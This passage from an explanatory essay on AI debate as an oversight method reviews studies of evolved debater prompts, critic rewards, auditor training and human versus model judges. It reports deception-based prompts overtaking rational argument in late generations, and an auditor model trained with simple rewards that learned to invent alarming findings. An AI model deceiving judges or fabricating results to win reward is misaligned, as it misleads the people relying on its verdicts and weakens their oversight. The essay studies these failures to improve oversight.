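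Honesty can also win at first and lose later. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) evolved prompts for debaters instead of training their weights. It began with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception, and held a tournament in each of 20 generations. Prompts with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, since one of the families consisted of prompts evolved to argue badly. In the run whose ratings the paper shows, rational argument led for most generations but deception overtook it in the last two, so a developer who stopped at generation 18 would have concluded that selecting for persuasion favours rational argument.

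One remedy is to reward the critic for restraint. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, met the same problem outside debate when they trained a model to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. With simple rewards, the model learned to make up alarming findings. They kept false alarms rare by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by adding harmless models to the training set. A debate developer could likewise add solutions known to be correct and reward the critic for conceding, though the game would then no longer be zero-sum.

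The judge may limit how much this helps. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions well when rewarded using true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could recognise which solutions were correct, but the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change for it to learn how to persuade the judge.

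People may make better judges than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about unfamiliar scientific topics. Human judges were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. Hearing a single advocate did not help them. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. But the debaters had not been trained to debate, so the study can't show how people would fare against a critic that had spent thousands of rounds learning what sways them. People are also too slow to judge every round of training, particularly when a single attempt at a task runs to millions of tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect models to do the judging while people write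 the rules and audit the results.
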